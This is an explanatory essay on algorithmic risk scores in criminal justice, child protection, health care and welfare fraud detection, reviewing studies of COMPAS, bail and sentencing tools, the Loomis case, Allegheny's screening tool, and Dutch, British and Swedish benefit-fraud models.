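If arrests are a biased measure of crime, a score could become worse at predicting arrests without becoming worse at predicting crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, use this argument against the view that fairer scores endanger the public. They criticise, among others, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, who estimated that equalising false positive rates would raise violent crime by 7 percent.

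They began with 60,789 COMPAS scores from ProPublica's data and compared Black people with otherwise similar people of other races. Black people's scores were 12 to 19 percent higher, depending on the method, and the researchers concluded that race had caused the difference. But the variables they list include age, sex, marital status and custody status but no measure of criminal history, so longer records could account for much of the gap. The data also mixed three scores, for rearrest, violence and missed court dates.

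A model trained on the scores exaggerated the racial disparity in them. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be high risk in the original scores and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. But the model was trained to predict COMPAS scores, not arrests. If 60 percent of people with a certain profile have high scores, a model that must choose one label for that profile will classify all of them as high risk. The result is a fair warning about such models, but it doesn't show that COMPAS amplified bias in arrests.

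Finally, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai adjusted the model to label similar shares of each group high risk, and checked it against later arrests. The adjusted model produced similar shares because it gave almost everyone the same label, apparently "low risk". The counts in their appendix show that 98 percent of Black defendants and 99 percent of the others received that label. The model flagged only 20 of the 441 people in the test who had a new arrest.

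A second version, meant to equalise error rates, was more useful. It correctly predicted whether people would be rearrested for 74 percent of Black defendants and 78 percent of the others, almost the same as before the adjustment. But it kept this accuracy by labelling fewer people high risk. The number of people labelled low risk who were then rearrested rose from 151 to 261, while the number labelled high risk who were not rearrested fell from 141 to 39.

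The researchers would answer that some of those extra arrests reflect biased policing. That may be true, but they did not measure actual offending, so they could not show how many. They also accept that an adjustment might correct too much. Their argument is strongest for drug arrests. Corbett-Davies and colleagues were predicting violent arrests, and if police catch a smaller share of Black violent offenders, correcting for that would not reduce the estimated increase in violent crime.

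### People who stayed in jail

Arrests also reveal little about the people a court detained, since they had no chance to commit a crime outside. Zilka and colleagues point out that researchers can test a risk score only on people who were released.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. Half have a 20 percent chance of a new arrest if released, and half have a 60 percent chance. The judge can partly tell them apart, perhaps because some have threatened a witness, and detains 40 of the riskier 50. Of the 60 who go home, about 16 will have a new arrest, or 27 percent. If the judge had released all 100, 40 percent would have had one. A score based on the people who went home would give every defendant with this record a 27 percent chance of a new arrest, and a court that followed it without looking for threats would release people who were, on average, riskier than the score predicted.

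This can also distort comparisons by race, and not always in the same direction as unequal policing. If the judge were stricter with Black defendants and detained all 50 of the riskier ones, only 20 percent of the Black defendants released would have a new arrest. Black defendants would then look safer than white defendants with the same record because the judge had detained more of them.

A court that detains everyone above a certain score will never find out which of them it could safely have released. A police force that never patrols the low-ranked boxes on its map has the same problem. To correct the score, the court would have to release some of the people rated dangerous.

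## Do risk scores change what judges decide?

A COMPAS score does harm only if it changes a judge's decision, and how much harm it does depends on what the judge would have decided without it. The best-known legal challenge to COMPAS came from a man who believed his scores had helped send him to prison.

### A secret formula in Wisconsin

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores, which were high for pretrial risk, reoffending and violence. The report warned that the scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence", but the prosecutor cited them. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record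 and the scores, and sentenced him to six years' confinement and five years' supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on three grounds. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether it was accurate. The score described a group of similar people, not him. It also took sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The court said Loomis could check the 21 answers listed in his report, such as his 12 previous arrests. It said group data could help a judge who also weighed other facts about him. It also said that because men reoffend more often than women, a score that ignored sex would misstate the risk for both.

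Checking the answers is only a partial remedy, since a formula can give too much weight to a fact that is correct. But the court also restricted how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live in the community under supervision. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report that includes COMPAS scores must also carry these warnings:

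- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk. The court cited ProPublica's analysis, then seven weeks old.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it on people in Wisconsin.
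- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

These rules are hard to apply. The court said judges could use a low score to keep somebody out of prison, but doing so means using the score to decide whether to imprison them. It is also hard to tell whether a score was decisive. The judge who sentenced Loomis said at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS, and the higher court accepted this. He may have been right, but he had an obvious reason to say so because his sentence was being challenged.

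Two justices wrote separately about these problems. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack stressed that judges could "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. She wrote that the court "needed all the help it could get", but her colleagues had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

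### How good are judges without a score?

If courts stopped using scores, judges would still have to predict what defendants will do. *Man and machine* describes a 1975 study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment on bail decisions, a simple rule using only two factors best described how three-quarters of the participants decided. An unaided judge may therefore also be using a short formula that nobody has written down or tested.

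The best case for scores comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; final version 2018), a study of bail in New York City. Jon Kleinberg had also co-written the proof about the limits of fair risk scores. The researchers used records of 758,027 people arrested between 2008 and 2013 to train and test a program that predicted who would miss a court date. They chose that outcome because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight, so "crime" in the study's main results means a missed court date.

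Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the program rated in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56 percent missed court and 63 percent were arrested for another crime. The judges might have known about these risks and chosen to accept them. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict judges with lenient ones. The two groups had similar cases because chance largely determined which judge was working when a case came up. If strict judges ranked defendants by risk, the extra people they jailed should have been the riskiest of those whom lenient judges released. But among judges in the second most lenient fifth, only a third of the extra people jailed came from that high-risk group.

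Stricter judges jailed an additional 13 percent of defendants compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, and reduced crime by 18.7 percent. They could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only an additional 6.3 percent of defendants if they had chosen them in order of predicted risk.

One reason was that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. According to *Man and machine*, they were most likely to release high-risk people when the charge was minor, and they treated low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Judges were also inconsistent. A second program, trained to imitate them, made better release decisions than they did. It had learned their usual habits but not the things that made them depart from those habits in particular cases, such as a defendant's appearance or the judge's mood. If judges had mostly been using valuable information missing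 from the file, the program should have done worse.

In the final version's simulation, the first program could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people without increasing crime. It could do either while reducing racial disparities in jail. When Kleinberg and colleagues trained the program to predict violence instead, the simulated rate of murder, rape and robbery fell by 57.3 percent with the same number of people in jail.

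No judge used the program, so these figures show what might happen if every judge always followed it. They also assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, which is too optimistic if judges jailed people because of warning signs missing from the file. The results were similar even under fairly extreme assumptions about such signs. But the program was far more elaborate than the formulas most courts use, so its results do not show that COMPAS or the Public Safety Assessment would do as well.

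A later study used the same records and made weaker assumptions about what judges wanted. Its author, Ashesh Rambachan, estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* *Man and machine* adds that a program did better than the judges on the kind of decisions where they made those mistakes. When the program replaced every decision, whether the results were better depended on how one weighed jailing fewer people against preventing misconduct.

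### Kentucky's old habits

The Intercept (2020) describes a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, a law professor, of what happened after Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory. In the first months, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, and by more among those rated low or moderate risk. Stevenson said judges then "were going back to their prior ways," and by the beginning of 2016 more than half of the initial increase had disappeared.

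In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Albright suggests that the initial jump came from the recommendations judges received rather than from what they learned about risk. Kentucky attached an explicit recommendation of lenient bail to some cases but not others, which let Albright separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent.

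The recommendation added nothing to the prediction, so it should have had no effect if it worked only by telling judges how risky a defendant was. Albright suggests that it instead made leniency safer for judges. They may be blamed if someone they release against advice commits a crime, but they have a defence if they followed the official recommendation. This also means that officials' choice of which scores lead to a recommendation of release, which data alone cannot settle, can matter as much as the accuracy of the scores.

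### Young defendants in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2003 to find people convicted of drug or property crimes who could safely stay out of prison. *Judging Risk* reports that 46 percent of those who qualified for the assessment in 2016 scored as low risk, which made them eligible for an alternative sentence.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but could not detect any improvement in public safety or any fall in the share of people sent to prison. In an earlier version, they reported that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

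Judges often departed from the recommendations to be lenient with young people. Age is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so formulas tend to rate 19-year-olds as high risk, but many judges also think they are less to blame. Their leniency would be a mistake if sentencing were only about prediction, but courts also consider what people deserve. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, fewer people went to prison but young people got longer sentences. According to *Man and machine*, reoffending also rose slightly in that simulation.

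Virginia is a harder test for a risk score than New York. A New York bail judge was supposed to consider one risk, but a sentencing judge in Virginia also has to weigh punishment, deterrence and rehabilitation, and so can agree with a score and still have good reason to ignore it.

### A coin toss in Dane County

Comparing decisions before and after a score is introduced can confuse the score's effect with that of other changes. Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by randomly choosing which bail cases would come with a Public Safety Assessment. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim results from 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* The county combined the assessment's three scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a "signature bond", which lets a defendant go home without paying a deposit. The researchers could work out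 the recommendation in every case, including those where the judge never saw it.

| | Judge did not see the assessment | Judge saw the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail, when the assessment recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail, when it recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

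Judges who had not seen the assessment still made the choice it recommended 70 percent of the time, so most of the agreement was not due to the assessment. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. Judges who saw it demanded cash bail more often from people for whom it recommended bail and less often from everyone else. These changes almost exactly cancelled out, so the assessment seems to have changed who had to pay but not how many people did.

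Showing judges the risk scores did not make their decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to somebody who then missed court or committed a crime, and demanding cash from somebody who would have done neither. The second is difficult to count because nobody knows how people who had to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

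Random assignment gets around this problem. Suppose each group has 100 defendants, and 60 people in the first group but only 57 in the second get a signature bond and stay out of trouble. Because defendants were assigned at random, both groups should have about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. So judges must have demanded cash unnecessarily from about three more people in the second group, even though nobody can tell which three. Researchers can compare the total number of mistakes in the two groups the same way, and in Dane County there was no significant difference.

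For missed court dates and violent crime, following the assessment every time would have led to significantly more mistakes than the judges' decisions did, mostly because it recommended cash bail when it was unnecessary. Replacing the judges with a large language model would also have made the decisions less accurate.

This result may not contradict the New York results, because the two studies tested different things. The New York program ranked people using detailed records and was held to the same jailing rate as the judges. The Dane County system used a nine-factor score, and officials had set its cut-offs so that it recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, compared with the judges' 25 percent. Some of its extra mistakes may come from those cut-offs rather than from poor ranking of defendants. A county could change the cut-offs without changing the score.

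*Man and machine* cites a review of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with 37 percent lower odds of incarceration. If courts would otherwise have jailed half of all defendants, that would be a substantial fall, to about 39 percent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the Dane County trial deserves more weight, although it covers only one county and one tool.

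### The same score for Black and white defendants

A score can affect racial gaps even if it treats everybody the same, because judges choose when to follow it. In a 2019 paper on Kentucky, Albright found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a similar white defendant when both were rated moderate risk. Criminal Legal News' *Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Inherent Biases and Prejudices* reports the same finding but credits the study to Stevenson. It quotes her as saying that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. If judges follow lenient advice more often for white people, a reform can help both groups and still widen the gap between them.

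Black defendants in Virginia tended to get longer sentences than white defendants, relative to what the score recommended. This shows that judges used their discretion unequally, but not that the score made sentencing more unequal, because judges had that discretion before the score existed.

In Dane County, the assessment made no significant difference to judges' error rates for either Black or white defendants. A review of 21 articles cited in *Man and machine* likewise found little evidence that risk tools increased racial disparities, but it also found that few of the studies were of good quality. So there is evidence from two states that judges depart from the same advice differently depending on the defendant's race, but no reliable evidence that introducing scores generally widens or narrows the racial gap in jailing.

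Making judges follow a score would not remove the gap either. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* examined a machine learning program for bail in New York City that had no data on race. The program recommended releasing white defendants at a rate 8 percentage points higher than that of Black defendants with the same potential for pretrial misconduct. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their program could reduce racial disparities in the same city, but that was relative to judges' decisions, so some disparity could remain.

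The 8-point gap, like ProPublica's false positive rates, compares people by what they would go on to do, so it does not mean the scores were miscalibrated.

### Does it help to keep a human in charge?

Police forces, courts and child-protection agencies defend their scores by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The Wisconsin court relied on this safeguard, expecting judges to set aside a score that did not fit the defendant.

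In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are unable to provide the required oversight. They have trouble telling when an algorithm is wrong, so they correct it in the wrong cases. The promise of human oversight also makes a poor algorithm easier to adopt and shifts the blame for its mistakes to the person using it. Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm is suitable, and that people can oversee it effectively, before using it.

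Some of the evidence supports him. *Man and machine* describes a laboratory experiment by Green and Yiling Chen in which people predicted more accurately with an algorithm's advice, but still less accurately than the algorithm alone. The Colombian police captains who most needed a corrected forecast were also likely to override it. The most direct evidence from a court is in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which examined bail judges' decisions to override an algorithm. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had picked which recommendations to override at random.

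But the other 10 percent were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. They seemed to make better use of facts the algorithm did not have. According to *Man and machine*, these judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. Only about six of the study's 62 judges did better than the algorithm, which is too few to say much about what makes a good judge.

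Dane County is a stronger argument for human discretion, because the judges there, as a group, were wrong less often than the recommendations. If the county had required judges to follow the recommendations, more people would have had to post bail unnecessarily. Judges in Virginia also used their discretion to take account of defendants' youth, which the score treated only as a sign of risk. Green is therefore right to criticize the assumption that a human will reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, but it would be wrong to conclude that courts should make judges follow the score.

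*Man and machine* found no evidence, in the studies it reviewed, for another common fear, that judges will simply defer to the scores. In Virginia, judges seemed to use them less over time. The more common problem so far is that judges often override the advice and seldom find out whether they were right to. Courts could record every override and compare results between judges who get similar cases, as Angelova and colleagues did. They could then show individual judges which kinds of override usually turn out badly.

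## What happened when welfare, child-protection and health agencies used risk scores?

In August 2016, three months after ProPublica published its analysis of COMPAS, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began scoring reports of child neglect. Staff can overrule the score, as judges can with COMPAS, and researchers have argued since then about whether it helps or harms Black families. Agencies that pay benefits or manage health care have had similar disputes. Biased records caused only some of the problems. One health-care company chose the wrong thing to predict, and in the Netherlands the rules on repaying benefits probably did more damage than any score.

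### Neglect reports in Pittsburgh

The law requires Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, to investigate every report of child abuse. Most reports are of neglect, and for those a screener decides whether to send an investigator to the home. Erin Dalton, who runs the county's Department of Human Services, said staff should not have to make as many as 16,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information", according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System’s Struggle*.

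The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gathers county records on everyone in the household, including earlier reports to child protection, court cases, time in jail and the child's birth record. It does not use race. The tool predicts whether a court will remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The screener sees the highest score of any child in the household, on a scale from 1 to 20. If that score is above 17 and one of the children is 16 or younger, the county investigates by default, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's approval.

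Before 2016, screeners could look up the same records, but they had little guidance on how to use them and never learned what happened to the families.

Allegheny County DHS's own description, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, calls the score the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". The score actually predicts removal from the home, which is a proxy for harm, as rearrest is for reoffending. A court can remove a child who would have been safe at home, and parents can hurt a child without the county finding out.

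### Who leaves a record?

In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks objected that the tool mostly has data on families who use public services. A parent who gets addiction treatment through a public programme leaves a record with the county, while one who pays for a private clinic does not. So two families with the same problems can get different scores because one is poor.

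Lopsided records do not prove that the score exaggerates the danger in poor homes. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that poverty itself increases maltreatment, and several studies in which racial gaps in foster care shrank or reversed once researchers accounted for income. The missing records may instead make the score too low for wealthier families who hurt their children.

*The Devil is in the Details* (2023) examined choices the tool's designers had made. Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and HRDAG, the group Lum and Isaac worked with on the Oakland study, carried out the audit. One choice was to count whether somebody had ever been in the county jail or used the county's mental health services, a record that a family can do nothing to improve.

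The auditors also questioned using the highest score in the household. Suppose 15 percent of children score above 17. If siblings' scores were independent, a household with one child would have a 15 percent chance of triggering the default investigation, and a household with four would have a 48 percent chance. Siblings share most of their records, so the real difference is smaller. But reports about Black children in the county tend to involve more children, so this rule probably affects Black families more.

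A third problem is that the scale from 1 to 20 ranks families without giving the probability of a removal. Only about 5 percent of all neglect reports led to a removal within three months, yet a score of 20 may make one sound almost certain. The county could change any of these choices without collecting new data.

### Did the tool widen the racial gap?

Before the county had the tool, it was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a neglect report about a Black child than one about a white child. Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 and found that this gap shrank by 3.3 points after the county began using the tool. Among reports with the highest scores, it shrank by 6 points, or about two thirds. Screeners also investigated more of these high-scoring reports overall, so the gap narrowed at least partly because they investigated more white families.

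The racial gap in removals fell by about half, from 3.7 points. To account for other changes in the county, the researchers also compared neglect reports with abuse reports, which the county investigates regardless of score. This comparison gave a similar estimate but with weaker statistical support.

They then counted two kinds of mistake, as shares of all neglect reports.

| | White children, before | White children, after | Black children, before | Black children, after |
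|---|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation, but a removal within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigation that confirmed no allegation | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Investigators never see the score, so it could not directly influence their conclusions. But two of the study's three authors, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool. A before-and-after comparison can also mislead if something else changed in 2016 that affected Black and white families differently. The gap in investigations narrowed overall, but that effect faded over time except among the highest scores.

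An independent evaluation in 2019 was less favourable. It found that the tool improved accuracy for children whose cases the county investigated but "may have slightly decreased accuracy" for the others, as quoted in MuckRock's *Faced with spikes in child abuse reports*. The later study covered a longer period and more than one version of the tool, which may explain why it found fewer missed cases.

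*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports that the tool's recommendations alone would have been more racially unequal than the decisions screeners made. In the team's original paper, the gap between Black and white children was 9 percentage points with the screeners and would have been 20 without them. This is consistent with the developers' result that screeners produced a smaller gap with the tool than without it.

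Rittenhouse and colleagues correctly object that the county never meant the tool to decide alone, but the default for scores above 17 comes fairly close to letting it do so. It therefore matters what would happen if supervisors stopped approving exceptions.

Screeners seem to have been better at spotting bad advice than most of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a period when a technical fault gave some families the wrong score, and found that screeners were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. Unlike Kentucky's judges, they also seemed equally willing to overrule the advice for Black and white families.

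*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in another child-protection agency, provides stronger evidence that a score can help. Researchers gave screeners scores for randomly selected reports, and the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children narrowed. Rittenhouse and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the experiment, add that fewer children went to hospital with injuries. However, only 4 percent of the children involved with the agency were Black, so the estimated change in the racial gap is imprecise.

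Allegheny County still uses its tool. Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado were using similar tools by 2024, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024). An Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center found that families in Allegheny were not allowed to know their scores, so parents could not correct mistakes in the records used to produce the scores.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

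The clearest case of a bad proxy comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use software to pick patients for programmes that give extra attention to people with complicated illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

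The software used insurance claims, but not race, to predict how much each patient's care would cost over the next year. A score in the top 3 percent automatically put a patient forward for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

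The score was calibrated, since it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Some Black patients may have found it harder to get to a doctor, which would keep their costs low however ill they were, and doctors may have treated others differently.

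To estimate how many people this affected, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The researchers also tried changing what a model predicts. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-scoring group under a model trained to predict total cost, and 26.7 percent under one trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then found the same problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tested a score that combined predictions of cost and health. Black patients still had more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, but the excess was 84 percent smaller.

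The company had chosen the wrong outcome to predict. This could be fixed because the hospital also had diagnoses and test results, which gave another measure of need. Courts have no second measure of crime, so they cannot correct COMPAS in the same way.

### Dutch parents accused of fraud

Parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare benefit from the tax office. According to *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, tens of thousands of families were falsely accused of fraud, and an algorithm played a leading role. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

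From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a model to score applications for the risk of mistakes or fraud, and staff checked those with high scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that using this input was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that in 2018 the tax office was still storing the dual nationality of 1.4 million people without needing it. The authority fined the tax ministry €2.75 million in 2021.

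Officials used the score to decide whom to check, but the benefit rules made the consequences of a check severe. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their own small share of the childcare bill lost the benefit for the whole year. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove a €200 payment could have to repay the full amount. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because those parents used the same childminding agency. The European AI & Society Fund's *How AI-driven welfare systems are deepening inequality and poverty across Europe* describes the debts, evictions and divorces that followed.

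A parliamentary inquiry, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), blamed ministers, civil servants, lawmakers and judges. That seems right. Removing nationality from the risk score might have spread the demands for repayment more evenly, but parents would still have lost thousands of euros over small mistakes.

### A secret system and a leaked-looking score sheet

Another Dutch system, SyRI, let agencies combine records on taxes, benefits, work, housing and debts to look for possible fraud. The government used it only in what it considered problem neighbourhoods. It kept the risk model secret, so nobody outside the government had been able to find out how SyRI chose people by the time a court ended its use.

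Civil liberties groups sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that a government may use data to fight fraud, but found that the law had too few safeguards for such a large intrusion and that nobody could check how the model worked. They saw a risk that SyRI would discriminate, but did not find that it had. The court treated secrecy as a reason to stop the system, whereas Wisconsin's Supreme Court, in the Loomis case, had responded to a secret formula by requiring written warnings.

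Rotterdam was more open about the score it used from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine Wired obtained the model and examined it in 2023. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including caseworkers' impressions. Lighthouse Reports found that the score depended partly on clothing and fluency in Dutch, and that it targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds.

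Some of the fault lay in these inputs. A caseworker's note about somebody's appearance is an opinion, but the model treated it as a fact. Fluency in Dutch can also be a proxy for a migrant background, much as location was for race in Oakland. The training data were also a problem, because they came from 12,707 earlier investigations and contained little information about people the city had never checked.

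### Amsterdam tries to build a fair one

Amsterdam wanted to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes when it developed Smart Check, a tool to help staff decide which welfare applications to investigate. Over five years, the city spent hundreds of thousands of euros, hired consultants, tested for bias and chose a type of model whose workings people could inspect. It also consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project.

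The model used 15 criteria that the city did not consider sensitive. The Digital Speaker's blog post *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that early versions still flagged migrants and men unfairly, and that the city tried to correct this by reweighting the training data.

A common way to reweight data gives each group the same rate of past problems. Suppose investigations found problems with 40 of 100 migrants and 20 of 100 Dutch nationals, or 30 percent overall. Each migrant with a problem then counts as 0.75 of a case, and each Dutch national with a problem counts as 1.5. The weights of everyone else change so that each group still adds up to 100. Both groups now have a weighted rate of 30 percent, so a model trained on the data is less likely to treat them differently.

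If investigators had been too suspicious of migrants, this could correct for some of their prejudice. But if part of the difference was real, or if new applicants differ from the old ones, the model may flag Dutch nationals too often.

Something like this may have happened in Amsterdam. When the city tried the tool on real applications, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women. Lighthouse Reports also found that the tool was no more effective than the caseworkers it was supposed to replace. *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in its algorithm register, gives September 2023 as the tool's end date. Officials shelved the whole project in autumn 2024 under growing political pressure.

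Privacy law stopped the city from giving journalists its data on real applicants, so the journalists sent their code to city officials, who ran it and returned only the totals. More agencies could allow audits this way, although the auditors have to trust the officials to run the code properly.

Amsterdam's failure does not prove that a fair model is impossible, but even a perfectly fair one would have been a poor use of the money if it did no better than caseworkers.

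### Britain's test for fraud

The British government has published unusually detailed figures on a similar model. People waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses machine learning to flag requests that may be fraudulent, and an employee then approves or refuses them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model flagged requests from different groups between April 2024 and March 2025, and how often employees refused the flagged requests. DWP counts each of these refusals as a correct flag.

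| Group | Compared with | Chance of a flag | Chance that a flag was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 times | 1.21 times |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

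The result for nationality resembles the dispute over COMPAS. The model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, but its flags were correct about equally often for both groups. This could mean that fraud was about twice as common among requests made in the name of non-UK nationals, some of which fraudsters may have made using false details. It could also mean that employees were too ready to refuse non-UK nationals, or that the model missed more fraud among UK nationals.

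The figures for older claimants are harder to defend. People aged 55 to 65 were nearly three times as likely to get a flag as people aged 35 to 44, but the flags on them were correct only 58 percent as often. The model was clearly too suspicious of them. (It flagged people over 65 at 49 times the comparison group's rate, but they made up only 0.1 percent of the data.)

DWP considers a result good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below it. The result for couples met that standard because they were less likely to be flagged and the flags on them were less likely to be correct. But a low second ratio is bad for couples, because it means a larger share of the checks on them was wasted on innocent people. If 40 percent of flags on single claimants were correct, only about 10 percent of flags on couples would be.

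DWP could not test for bias by race or sex because too few flagged claimants had answered its questions about either. Amnesty International said in evidence that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The department promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

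For people with valid requests, a flag usually meant waiting one extra day, which is far less serious than a night in jail or a demand for €10,000. The benefits were also small. Trendall reports that the model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, from about 7,000 refused requests, while DWP paid out 1.4 million advances in a single year. DWP found that the model was about three times as good at detecting fraud as a random sample, but it has not disclosed the model's cost.

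In August 2026 the IMA, a watchdog for European citizens' rights, closed its inquiry into the model. *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) records that DWP showed the watchdog classified information, and that the watchdog was satisfied nationality was not an input. That rules out the most direct form of discrimination, which Dutch parents suffered, but it does not explain why non-UK nationals got more than twice as many flags, because other inputs can vary with nationality.

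Two months later, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it included none of the figures. In November 2026 the department was testing another model, this time to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

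In June 2025, Sweden's data protection regulator, IMY, began to examine a similar system, which selected parents for checks when they claimed benefits for looking after a sick child. Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* reports that journalists had found the system too often wrongly flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, low earners and people without degrees. The social insurance agency stopped using the model that summer. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case in November because the model was no longer in use, without ruling on whether it had been lawful.

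### When does an investigation feed the next score?

Lower spending on Black patients in a single year was enough to make the hospital software's scores unfair to them, even without a feedback loop. A loop is possible, since patients who get no extra help may continue to cost little. But the programme also aims to reduce the costs of patients who do get help, which would lower their scores too. Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure either effect over time.

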